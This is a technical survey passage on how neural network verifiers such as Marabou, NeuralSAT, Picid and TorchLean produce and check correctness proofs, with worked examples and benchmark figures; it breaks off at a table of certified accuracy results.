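- The path from the verified function to a running program. For speed, users can have Imandra extract the checker as ordinary OCaml code, in which case they rely on the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler, as well as on the hardware.
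- The parser, which reads Marabou's proof from a JSON file. If it mixed up two columns of the matrix, the theorem would hold for the wrong matrix.
- The translation from the network file and the property to A, l, u and C.

The translation from network file to query is the most serious of these, because Marabou performs it, and the verified checker, like the C++ one, would accept a valid proof of the wrong query. The theorem also takes every entry of l and u as given, including the bounds on hidden neurons, which Marabou computes. A bound that is too tight, whether on an input or a hidden neuron, would leave some inputs unexamined. A second program could build the query from the network file and compare it with Marabou's. The team plans to go further and prove the translation correct.

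### From one network to a whole control system

A network is usually one component of a larger system, and engineers want to know whether the whole system is safe. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide this question in two. They use a verifier to show that the network has some property ψ, and a theorem prover to show that the system is safe with any controller that has ψ. The second proof does not depend on the network's internals.

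Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the car's sideways position changes by its velocity plus the wind, and its velocity changes by the network's output. The network receives the current and the previous sensor reading. The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The property ψ requires that, for readings between -3.25 and 3.25,

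|output + 2 × (current reading) - (previous reading)| < 1.25.

It takes only a little algebra to see why this is enough. Write the output as -2 × (current reading) + (previous reading) + e, with e between -1.25 and 1.25. When this goes into the equations of motion, the old position and velocity cancel, and the next position is

(change in wind) - 2 × (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + e.

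Its size is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is therefore below 3.25 in size, so ψ still applies and the argument repeats at the following step. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air, it stays within 3 units of the middle forever. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that compute which states the system can reach step by step can rarely go beyond a few hundred steps.

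Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks, links the two halves. Its compiler turns a specification into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and definitions for the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The team proved the car safe in all four. In the provers, the network is an undefined function and ψ is assumed without proof. It is an axiom in Rocq and Imandra, and an explicit assumption of every theorem that uses it in Isabelle. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if somebody alters the network after verification, but only the Agda and Rocq versions use the stored results.

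The second example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network has five inputs, including the patient's weight and current drug concentration, and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The aim is to keep the concentration below a safe limit at all times, under a standard model in which the body absorbs each dose and then eliminates it. The team requires doses to be far enough apart that the concentration from earlier ones is already falling, so ψ only needs to state that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within the limit. The time of this peak involves a logarithm, which Marabou cannot handle. Vehicle therefore uses fractions slightly above and below the values needed, and Rocq proves that they are valid bounds. The full Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines.

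These proofs depend on Vehicle passing the same property to Marabou and to the prover. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch low, but the generated files they print contain a likely example. The car's software rescales each reading x before passing it to the network. In the Agda and Imandra files the result is (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file omits the brackets, which makes it x + 4/8. Rocq cannot detect this because the property is stated as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof.

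The exported file for the dosing device has a smaller flaw. It requires every dose to be above zero, even when the concentration is exactly at the limit, where any positive dose exceeds it. The excess is at most about 0.00004 on a limit of 30, which is medically irrelevant, but the exported axioms still contradict the condition the safety proof relies on. The paper does mention that the team had to adapt the specification because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities.

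The verified checker could in principle replace these axioms with theorems, but nobody has connected the two yet. Daggitt and colleagues describe this as future work, and for now their proofs rely on Marabou's answers. Connecting them would require defining the actual network in the prover and proving that the checker's matrix and bounds describe it correctly. This would be hard for realistic networks. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported only three kinds of operation, according to Daggitt and colleagues, while PyTorch, a standard library for building networks, has about 3,500.

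## Proof formats for other verifiers and the size of proofs

Marabou can supply multipliers because it runs Simplex, which produces them as a by-product. NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN (a tool built around β-CROWN) rely mainly on bound propagation, so they usually have no Simplex run to take multipliers from. The group that develops NeuralSAT designed a proof format for such tools that leaves the multipliers out (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*).

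### A certificate made only of case splits

The format, APTP (activation pattern tree proofs), relies on the fact that NeuralSAT, αβ-CROWN, Marabou and several other verifiers all split on the phases of ReLUs. They use different methods to rule out a counterexample in each case, but the tree of splits has the same form in all of them. To produce a certificate, a verifier only has to record the phases that define each case when it closes that case.

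An APTP file declares the inputs, outputs and ReLUs, states the input box and the negated property, and then lists the leaves of the tree. In the running example, with N_1 for the first ReLU, the list of leaves is

(or (and (< N_1 0)) (and (>= N_1 0)))

where N_1 < 0 means that the ReLU is inactive. The file contains no weights, because the checker reads them from the ONNX file. The paper's own example has four ReLUs and four leaves. One leaf says only that the fourth ReLU is inactive, so it covers all eight combinations of phases of the other three.

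### Solving each leaf again

The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the leaves form a proper tree in which every split has both phases. It must then work out for itself that no leaf contains a counterexample. To do this, it describes the network, the box and the negated property as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the program has a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

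y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a·u, y ≤ z - l(1 - a).

The third constraint forces y to be 0 when a = 0, and the last forces y to equal z when a = 1, so a represents the phase. At each leaf, the checker fixes a for the ReLUs listed there and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to test whether the constraints still have a solution. It accepts the certificate if Gurobi finds no leaf with a solution.

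The paper's correctness argument treats each leaf as an ordinary linear program, but this is only true if the leaf fixes the phase of every unstable ReLU. In the experiments, hundreds of phases typically remained unfixed, and Gurobi had to search through them. The checker therefore contains its own complete search procedure and could in principle settle the whole query from a file without any splits, so the tree only guides how the work is divided. The checker also uses this search to save work. After closing a leaf, it tries the parent node, and if Gurobi finds no solution there either, it skips everything else below that node.

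APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with roughly 20,000 lines for NeuralSAT or αβ-CROWN. But users must also trust Gurobi, a large closed-source program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. Users must also trust the checker's calculation of the bounds l and u.

The group describes its algorithm as proven correct, but the proof is a short argument on paper that assumes a correct solver. It also ran CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program, on a simplified version about 100 lines long. This version had no optimisations and used a simple sum in place of Gurobi's answer. CrossHair confirmed the expected result on 58 paths before it ran out of time.

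### Results on 400 robustness queries

Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 16 image classifiers with 64 to 3,920 neurons. For each network, they sampled local robustness queries until they had 25 that were UNSAT. They left out ACAS Xu because verifiers can solve it without splitting on ReLUs, and residual networks because the checker does not support them. Verification, proof production and checking had a combined limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

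NeuralSAT and APTPchecker completed 363 of the 400 queries (91%), while Marabou and its own checker completed 70 (18%), only one of them on a convolutional network. These figures compare whole toolchains, so a query that Marabou cannot solve in time counts as a failure for its checker, even though the checker never received a proof.

The conference slides by Duong and colleagues contain a fairer comparison. The group took 54 queries that Marabou had solved, extracted APTP proofs from them and timed both checkers. Marabou's checker took a median of 4 seconds and a mean of 204, while APTPchecker took a median of 3 and a mean of 9. The slides must have swapped the two column labels, since they give 204 seconds as the median and 4 as the mean for Marabou's checker, and if half of the checks took at least 204 seconds, the mean could not be below 102. Both checkers need only a few seconds for a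 typical proof, but APTPchecker has a much lower mean because it is much faster on the hard ones. Its slowest check took 38 seconds, against 785 for Marabou's checker.

The group had NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN write proofs in two configurations each, and the checker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of them. In each verifier's best configuration, NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves with 601 unsettled ReLUs per leaf, while αβ-CROWN's averaged 230 leaves with 414 unsettled ReLUs per leaf. αβ-CROWN had done more of the splitting, which left easier problems for the checker. A few trees had thousands of leaves, and the largest had more than 10,000. The checker also failed on some small trees because Gurobi could not solve their leaves in time.

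The most useful optimisation was to look, before checking any leaves, for ReLUs that keep the same phase throughout the input box, since these do not need a 0-or-1 variable. It increased the number of completed queries by 36% on its own and by 46% when combined with the test of parent nodes.

### Storing multipliers or solving for them

A leaf in Marabou's format can be long, but checking it is easy and takes a predictable amount of work. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and Marabou's encoding has two rows for each, so a list of multipliers can contain about 600 numbers. An APTP leaf that lies 15 splits deep contains only 15 phases, but checking it can require an exponential search.

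Converting a Marabou proof to APTP is much easier than the reverse. It only requires deleting the multipliers and lemmas and keeping the tree of splits, although some leaves may then be harder to solve. Converting an APTP proof to Marabou's format requires finding multipliers for every leaf. A leaf with unsettled ReLUs may have none, as at the root of the running example, and the converted proof then needs more leaves than the original.

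Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes to store more than Marabou does. In this scheme, from December 2025, any solver can do the search, but each of its steps must come with multipliers that are exact fractions. Let the constraints be Av ≤ b, with one row per inequality, and let y be a list of multipliers that are all at least 0. There are two kinds of certificate:

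- If yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0, the constraints have no solution. This is a Farkas certificate and closes a case.
- If yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ, every solution satisfies cᵀv ≤ τ. This justifies a new bound or any other linear constraint that the solver has derived.

For example, suppose a ReLU has the input s = -2x - 0.2, where x ≥ 0. Adding twice -x ≤ 0 to s + 2x ≤ -0.2 gives s ≤ -0.2. The multipliers 2 and 1 therefore prove that the ReLU is always inactive, so the solver never has to split on it.

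The condition yᵀA = 0 is stricter than Marabou's test, which allows variables to remain in the sum and uses their bounds to find the sum's largest value. If a rounded multiplier leaves 0.001x in the sum, Gokavarapu's checker rejects the certificate. The solver can cancel this term by adding the right multiple of a bound on x, but it must do so in exact arithmetic before writing the certificate.

Gokavarapu also proves that if a set of constraints on d variables has no solution, some certificate uses at most d + 1 of the constraints, however many there are. This keeps certificates short when a solver has derived many extra constraints. It helps less with large networks, because every neuron adds variables and so increases d.

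The proposal's examples are small enough to work by hand, with at most two ReLUs, and the paper lists no experiment on a trained network among its contributions. The paper therefore offers no evidence about how large the fractions become or how long checking takes for networks of realistic size.

### Why proofs grow, and how to shorten them

Each split replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with k splits on every path has 2ᵏ leaves, more than a million for k = 20. Marabou also stores a lemma, with its own list of multipliers, for every bound that a ReLU rule gives, before it is clear whether any contradiction will depend on that bound. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports an average of about 302,000 lists per proof on ACAS Xu, counting both lemmas and leaves.

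That paper, from November 2025, presents three algorithms for removing lemmas. The first starts when Marabou finds a contradiction at a leaf. It adds up the rows, weighted by the stored multipliers, and notes which bounds determine the largest value of the sum. It keeps any lemma that supplied one of these bounds and examines that lemma's multipliers in the same way, until only bounds from the query or from splits remain. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, it can delete the lemma if no leaf needed it.

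The second algorithm also removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but could do without. In the paper's example, the rows at a leaf add up to

-f₁ + b₃ - 2f₂ - 4f₃ + 2y,

where the f's are at least 0 and y is at most -1. A lemma states that b₃ ≤ 0, so the largest value is -2. Without the lemma, b₃ could be as large as 1, and the largest value would be -1. This is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary. When a leaf uses several lemmas, the algorithm removes those with the smallest effect first and stops before the total effect exceeds the available slack. As printed, it also removes a lemma if this would use up the slack exactly, which would leave a largest value of 0 and make the proof fail.

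The third algorithm changes the order and first tries to remove the lemmas that depend on the most others, since their removal may make those unnecessary too. The paper calls the best of its algorithms 37–82% better on proof size and 30–88% better on checking time, depending on the benchmark, at the cost of 7–20% more verification time. These are the averages for the third algorithm:

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers, before | After | Checking time before (s) | After (s) |
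|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| cersyve (control) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| CORA (digit images) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 |
| MaxLeaky (small test network) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robotics | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

The algorithms remove only lemmas, so at least four-fifths of the lists in the original ACAS Xu proofs were unnecessary lemmas. These lemmas also used a lot of memory. With a 16 GB limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. With the first algorithm alone, it ran out on none, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107. The other two algorithms produced slightly smaller proofs but ran out of memory on 11 and 20 queries.

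None of this reduces the number of leaves, but Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use the same analysis to do so in *Picid*, a verifier that combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that chooses the splits. When Marabou closes a case, Picid examines the proof to see which splits the contradiction used. If it used only two of ten, those two phases cannot occur together anywhere in the tree, and CaDiCaL receives a clause that rules out the combination. On ACAS Xu, using a single processor core, Picid found 98 UNSAT answers and Marabou found 84. On the queries that all the tested configurations solved, Picid took 256 seconds on average, compared with Marabou's 647.

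### Proofs about a simplified network

Another way to shrink a proof is to verify a smaller, simplified network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* splits the proof into two parts. One shows that the simplified network has no counterexample, and the other shows that its possible outputs include every output of the original. Together they prove that the original has no counterexample either.

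The scheme uses CORA, a verification toolbox that removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. In the running example, suppose that x is limited to [-0.2, 0.2]. The second ReLU then lies between 0 and 0.2, and replacing it with this interval gives

m = 0.25 + x - ReLU(x) + (something between 0 and 0.2).

Since x - ReLU(x) is at least -0.2, the margin is at least 0.05. The first part of the proof is this calculation, and the second only has to show that ReLU(-x) stays within [0, 0.2]. On the full box [-1, 1], the interval would be [0, 1], and the simplified margin at x = -1 could be as low as -0.75. The original margin there is 0.25, so this counterexample is spurious, and the verifier has to put neurons back and try again.

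Any fast verifier can make these attempts, because the scheme starts producing proofs only after an attempt has returned UNSAT. The simplified network contains intervals where an ordinary network has constants, so the scheme also translates it into a form that Marabou accepts. The paper presents work in progress and does not yet include an implementation or evaluation. The expected considerable reduction in proof size is plausible for networks with many similar neurons, but the paper has no measurements to support it.

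### Obstacles to a common format

VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, aims to require proofs eventually, which would be easier if all entrants used one format. APTP is one candidate. Picid uses another, Alethe, which already has several checkers and was designed for solvers such as cvc5. An Alethe proof is a list of steps, each with the name of the rule that justifies it. Picid translates CaDiCaL's log into logical steps and Marabou's multipliers into steps that use a rule for linear arithmetic. That rule needs a multiplier for each bound as well as for each row, so Picid computes the missing ones in exact arithmetic.

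The team checked the proofs with Carcara, an independent program that also uses exact arithmetic but that nobody has formally verified. When Picid ran on a single core, 510 of the 514 proofs that Carcara finished checking were valid, or 99.2%, slightly less than the "over 99.9%" that the paper reports. One proof was invalid, and three had holes, which are steps that Picid marks as unproven because its multipliers failed a test. On one query, Picid wrongly returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. The holes in its proof showed which cases could contain the error.

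Isac and colleagues also wanted to compare their proofs with NeuralSAT's, but could not generate any NeuralSAT proofs because of technical problems. The proofs would not have been directly comparable anyway, because an Alethe checker requires a justification for every step, while an APTP file relies on the solver for each leaf. Someone would first have to solve each leaf and write down the justification.

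Differences between verifiers are a further obstacle, because a proof format needs a rule for every kind of step a verifier takes, and developers keep inventing new ones to make their tools faster. Until a rule exists, they have to disable the new step, leave a gap in the proof or let the checker redo the work. APTP avoids much of this problem by not recording how a verifier closed a case, but its checker handles only networks that Gurobi can represent with the ReLU constraints above. Picid also supports only ReLU networks so far, and its team lists proofs for incomplete methods, such as bound propagation without case splits, as future work.

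## Checking bound-propagation certificates in Lean

Bound propagation can sometimes prove a property without case splits, when the first lower bound on the margin is already positive. The certificate can then be the list of bounds, with one pair for each step of the network's computation, and a checker can recompute each pair from the earlier ones. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) describe such a checker, which they built in Lean. Like Imandra, Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Their library also lets users define, train and run networks in Lean, so proofs and programs can refer to the same network.

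### One graph and several kinds of number

TorchLean stores a network as a graph. Each node has an operator, such as "linear" or "ReLU", and a list of the nodes that supply its inputs. Every node comes after its inputs, so a program can process the graph in a single pass.

The graph doesn't fix what kind of values the nodes hold. Separate Lean definitions state what each operator does with real numbers, with rounded numbers, with intervals and with linear functions, which gives one graph several meanings. For the running example, m(x) = 0.25 + x - ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), they are:

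| Values in the graph | Result for m |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | exactly 0.25 for every x |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.25 at x = 0.5, but about 0.249999985 at x = 0.01 |
| Intervals | [-1.75, 2.25] for x in [-1, 1] |
| Linear functions | m ≥ -0.25 + (0.5 - α)x for x in [-1, 1] |

TorchLean connects these rows with theorems, including a proof that the interval result always contains the real-number result. Both results come from the same graph, so the bounds must be for the same network as the theorem.

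Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are fast, but their arithmetic is opaque to Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. George and colleagues therefore wrote a second version, IEEE32Exec, which defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean. They proved that its basic operations return the correctly rounded real result, as long as nothing overflows. IEEE32Exec is extremely slow. In one experiment, a short search for inputs that break a controller's stability condition took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec. It remains an assumption that a particular processor or GPU behaves like IEEE32Exec.

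### From PyTorch to ONNX to a verifier

Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch and export it to an ONNX file, which the verifier converts to its own internal form. Each conversion can change the function. Some exporters run the program once on a sample input and record the operations. Suppose a program returns x if x is positive and -x otherwise. If the sample input is 2, the recorded graph returns x for every input. A verifier could then correctly prove that the graph's output is never positive on [-1, 0], although the program returns 1 at x = -1.

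Other errors are harder to notice because the result looks normal. For example, if a batch has as many inputs as the network has classes, a program can add the per-class constants along the wrong axis and still produce a table of the right size. George and colleagues point out that a certificate can be valid for a computation that uses the wrong axis or padding, even though this isn't the intended computation. In TorchLean, a tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. The meaning of an ONNX operator depends on which version of the operator set the file declares.

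A network written in TorchLean doesn't need to go through ONNX. Lean translates the program into the graph, and the same graph is used to run the network, compute gradients and propagate bounds. George and colleagues proved that this translation preserves the output for a restricted class of programs. They leave a theorem for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

Most networks do not start out in Lean, however. For benchmark queries, a Python script converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a JSON file for Lean, and nobody has proved the script correct. TorchLean can also capture a graph directly from PyTorch or JAX, but the project's overview, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, warns that its checks do not prove that the captured graph matches the Python program. An imported network may therefore still differ from its graph in Lean, but TorchLean confines this gap to one conversion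 that users can inspect.

### CROWN's lines and the slope α

CROWN is the method behind the linear functions in the table. It encloses each ReLU between two lines. Let z be the ReLU's input, with limits l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is itself a straight line on that range and needs no approximation. Otherwise, CROWN uses

- the upper line ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l), and
- a lower line ReLU(z) ≥ αz, with any slope α between 0 and 1.

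The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph lies below the line between those ends. The lower line is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The sign in front of a ReLU determines which line to use. In the running example ReLU(x) has a minus sign, so a lower bound on m needs its upper line, (x + 1)/2. ReLU(-x) has a plus sign and needs its lower line, -αx. Together they give the bound in the table, whose lowest value over the box is

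-0.25 - |1/2 - α|.

Every α between 0 and 1 therefore gives a correct bound, such as -0.45 for α = 0.3, and α = 0.5 gives the best one. In a real network every unstable ReLU has its own slope, and α-CROWN adjusts all of them together by gradient ascent on the final bound. The checker only has to confirm that each slope lies between 0 and 1 and redo the sum, regardless of how the search found the slopes. The range test is necessary because a slope of 1.5 would put the lower line at 1.5 for x = -1, above the true value of ReLU(-x), which is 1.

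CROWN can also bound a margin directly instead of bounding each score separately. TorchLean's guide *Verification* gives an example with scores x and x - 0.1 for x in [0, 1]. The first score is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.9, so separate bounds only show that the margin is at least -0.9. If CROWN bounds the difference, x cancels and the margin is exactly 0.1.

### When the checker accepts a bound

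The checker goes through the graph in order. At each node, it recomputes the bounds from those of the node's inputs and compares them with the claimed bounds. It accepts a claimed bound that is equal to or looser than the recomputed one, but accepts a tighter one only if it has further proof.

With α = 0.5, the recomputed lower bound on m is -0.25. The checker accepts a claimed lower bound of -0.3, because it follows from -0.25, but rejects a claim of -0.2. The rejected claim is true, since m is always 0.25, but the lines do not prove it. The outside tool would have to supply more evidence, such as a case split.

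TorchLean does not apply this rule everywhere. For certificates with slopes, George and colleagues also describe a test that requires the claimed and recomputed bounds to match after rounding to a common grid, and the guide mentions a tolerance that allows for decimal numbers in the JSON file. Such a test would reject the harmless claim of -0.3. It could also accept a claim that is tighter than the recomputed bound by less than the tolerance. When the margin is very close to zero, a tiny negative lower bound could therefore pass as a tiny positive one. A checker can avoid this by using its own recomputed bound in the final test.

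### What Lean proves and what it only runs

The soundness proof has two parts. The first shows, for each operator, that if the inputs lie within their bounds, the output lies within the bounds that the checker recomputes. The second extends this to the whole graph by induction, since every node comes after its inputs. The second part, in TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Proofs.GraphCrownCertSoundness*, works for any recomputation rule for which the first has been proved, so plain CROWN, α-CROWN and other variants can share it and need only their own operator proofs.

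| Status | Parts of TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | Interval and CROWN bounds contain the real-number values, for supported operators and under the theorems' assumptions; the translation to the graph is correct for a restricted class of programs |
| Run in Lean | Bound propagation and certificate checks in ordinary floating point; operators that the proofs do not cover yet |
| Outside Lean | The search for slopes and splits, the conversion from ONNX, and GPU code |

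The interval theorem covers addition, subtraction, multiplication, linear layers, ReLU and a few smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The guide does not list convolution among the covered operations, although TorchLean can run convolutional networks.

"Checked in Lean" can also mean only that a checker written in Lean ran and accepted the certificate, much as a checker in any other language would. According to the overview, a guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem and its assumptions, and a Lean proof requires the kernel to confirm the acceptance. The kernel cannot do this for a calculation in built-in floating point. The soundness theorem is about real numbers, and TorchLean still lacks a proof connecting it to a CROWN calculation with rounding.

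Another assumption is that the certificate's interval bounds on each ReLU's input are correct. The checker uses these bounds to choose the lines. For certificates that also fix ReLU phases, TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Cert.AlphaBetaCROWN* describes the bounds as trusted for the purposes of the theorem. As with Marabou's bounds on hidden neurons, a bound that is too tight could make an accepted certificate wrong for some inputs. Users can guard against this by running TorchLean's separate interval checker on the same bounds.

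### The networks, and how long checking takes

George and colleagues tested bound propagation on 30 queries about fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. The queries follow the VNN-COMP format:

| Method | Where it ran | Queries proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
| CROWN on the margin | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
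| α-CROWN | outside Lean, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN | outside Lean, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

The last two rows show the outside tool's results, which the paper counts as claims about the network only once Lean has replayed the bounds. Lean itself proved fewer than half as many queries as the tool, and checking took longer than searching. Lean ran these calculations in built-in 64-bit floating point, so the six successes do not count as kernel-checked proofs.

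Importing the slopes saved time but did not prove any more queries. George and colleagues conclude that a certificate needs more information, such as better bounds on the hidden neurons or case splits. In the running example, if the verifier had only the looser bounds [-2, 2] on the first ReLU's input, the upper line would be (x + 2)/2 instead of (x + 1)/2, and the best lower bound on m over all choices of α would drop from -0.25 to -0.75.

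The paper's other robustness experiment uses a much simpler classifier for images of 8 × 8 pixels. It has 64 inputs, ten scores and no ReLUs, so CROWN has nothing to approximate. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust when each input may change by up to 0.02. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and at most 0.057. These times show that the checker adds little overhead of its own, but they are almost no help in predicting how long checks would take for deep networks.

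The remaining case studies concern controllers and networks that approximately solve differential equations. They use the same bounds to show that, throughout a region, a controller meets a stability condition or a network's error in the equation stays small. The experiments cover a wide range of uses, but only the 30 queries come from a standard verification benchmark.

### Checking a full branch-and-bound run

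TorchLean cannot yet check a full run of αβ-CROWN. It can read a file that lists the leaves of the search, but the file omits most of the proof. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* documents the format. Each leaf consists of a part of the input box, lower bounds and a threshold for each bound. Lean checks that the leaf lies inside the root box, that the lists have matching lengths and that at least one lower bound exceeds its threshold. It does not recompute the lower bounds, so αβ-CROWN remains in the trusted base.

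For the running example, a valid file could contain the leaves [-1, 0] and [0, 1], each with a lower bound of 0.25 and a threshold of 0. But a file with only [-1, -0.5] and [0.5, 1] would also pass the documented checks, which don't require the leaves to cover the root box. The checks also don't require the root box to match the one in the query. The current exporter computes the root box from the leaves, so if the leaf [-1, 0] were missing, the file would give [0, 1] as the root. George and colleagues describe a branch-and-bound checker that tests coverage and every leaf's bounds, but the documented format does not provide for those tests.

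When αβ-CROWN splits the input box, Lean would still have to compare the root box with the query, confirm that the leaves cover the root box, and run its CROWN checker on each leaf. If the 14.21 seconds in the table cover all 30 queries, one pass takes about half a second. At that rate, a tree with 10,000 leaves would take more than an hour.

Splits on ReLU phases, which verifiers use for networks with many inputs, are harder to check. TorchLean's certificates can mark each ReLU as active, inactive or undecided, and the checker compares the mark with the limits on the ReLU's input. On the full box [-1, 1], it would reject an active mark for the first ReLU, because the lower limit is -1. On [0, 1], it would accept the mark and use ReLU(x) = x exactly. But fixing a hidden neuron's phase does not normally restrict the permitted inputs to a smaller box, so interval arithmetic may be unable to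 confirm the mark.

Recording a ReLU's phase correctly may not be enough to prove the bound. Take the margin 0.25 + ReLU(x) on [-1, 1], in the case x ≥ 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with x gives 0.25 + x, which falls to -0.75 at x = -1, even though that input is outside this case. β-CROWN subtracts a nonnegative multiple of x, which still gives a valid lower bound when x ≥ 0. With a multiplier of 1, x cancels and the bound is 0.25. TorchLean's certificates record the phase but have no field for this multiplier, so the checker cannot reproduce such a bound.

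Farkas certificates can include a split condition, since it is one more inequality to multiply and add. The verifier ny already expresses CROWN bounds as Farkas certificates. Each certificate lists the inequalities behind a bound and their multipliers as exact fractions, and ny's developers say that a separate checker called Clean can replay it from start to finish.

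## Proving the certifier correct instead of checking each result

The checkers described so far examine each result separately. The alternative is to prove once that the program that computes the bounds is correct, so that its results need no certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents such a program, written in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each routine must achieve and an automatic verifier proves that the code does so. Proving a program correct takes about ten times the effort of writing it, by an estimate they cite, so they chose a method much simpler than branch and bound.

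### From a margin to a certified radius

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For example, the function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. Tobler and colleagues measure changes to the input using Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the permitted inputs form a ball instead of a box.

Suppose the margin over some rival class is m at the given input and has Lipschitz constant L. Within distance ε the margin can fall by at most Lε, so it stays positive if m > Lε. The certifier tests this for every rival. If the scores are 4, 2.5 and 1, the margins are 1.5 and 3. With Lipschitz constants of 3 and 7.5, they stay positive for radii below 0.5 and 0.4, so the certifier can certify any radius below 0.4. The class with the lowest score sets the limit here because the margin over it can change faster.

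The certifier computes the constants from the weights. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The product of the norms of all layers but the last therefore bounds how much a change in the input can grow before it reaches the last layer. For the last layer, the certifier subtracts the rival's row of weights from the winner's and multiplies the product by the length of the difference.

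This product can be far too large. In the running example, the hidden values x, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) have input weights 1, 1 and -1, and the margin adds them up with weights 1, -1 and 1. Both lists of weights have length √3, so the constant is 3 and the certified radius is just under 0.25/3, or about 0.083, even though the margin is 0.25 everywhere. The product combines the worst case for each layer, so it does not account for the cancellation between layers, which the two-leaf proof does.

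### Norms that are never too small

The method goes back to a certifier and training procedure that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. Their program estimates norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, whose norm is 2, the first estimates from the vector (1, 1) are 1.58 and 1.96. The estimates approach 2 from below, and a norm that is too small makes the certified radius too large.

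Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which replaces M with MᵀM at each step and so squares the operator norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the operator norm. Taking the root that undoes the squaring therefore always gives a valid upper bound on the operator norm of the original M. In the same example, the first estimate is √5 ≈ 2.236. After one step the diagonal entries are 4 and 1, and the estimate is the square root of √17, about 2.031. After two steps they are 16 and 1, and the estimate is the fourth root of √257, about 2.001.

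The program works with exact fractions. To keep them short, it rescales the matrix at every step, cuts the entries to 16 decimal places, and then adds a bound on the error this causes. It takes square roots by Heron's method, which also approaches the answer from above. For √2, it gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and so on.

### What Dafny proves, and the bugs it rules out

Dafny proves two main statements. The first is that the norm routine returns a number at least as large as the true operator norm. The second is that if the certification routine accepts a list of scores at radius ε, then every input that produces those scores has the same class as all inputs within ε of it. The proofs assume three standard facts of linear algebra: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds, the operator norm of MᵀM is the square of the operator norm of M, and the Frobenius norm is at least the operator norm.

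The unverified program of Leino and colleagues shows why it matters to prove the code correct as well as the mathematics. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling. If a layer's weights are small enough, this addition is large relative to the length and makes the estimated norm too small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The program then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58, but the team found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

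A second bug made the program certify any output whose scores are all equal, at every radius, although the input that produced it may lie exactly on the boundary between two classes. A third problem was that rounding turned the constants of networks with extremely small weights into 0.

### Certified accuracy and cost

The team tested the Dafny program on three image classifiers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.3 on a digit image allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.01 each.

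| | MNIST (digits) | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
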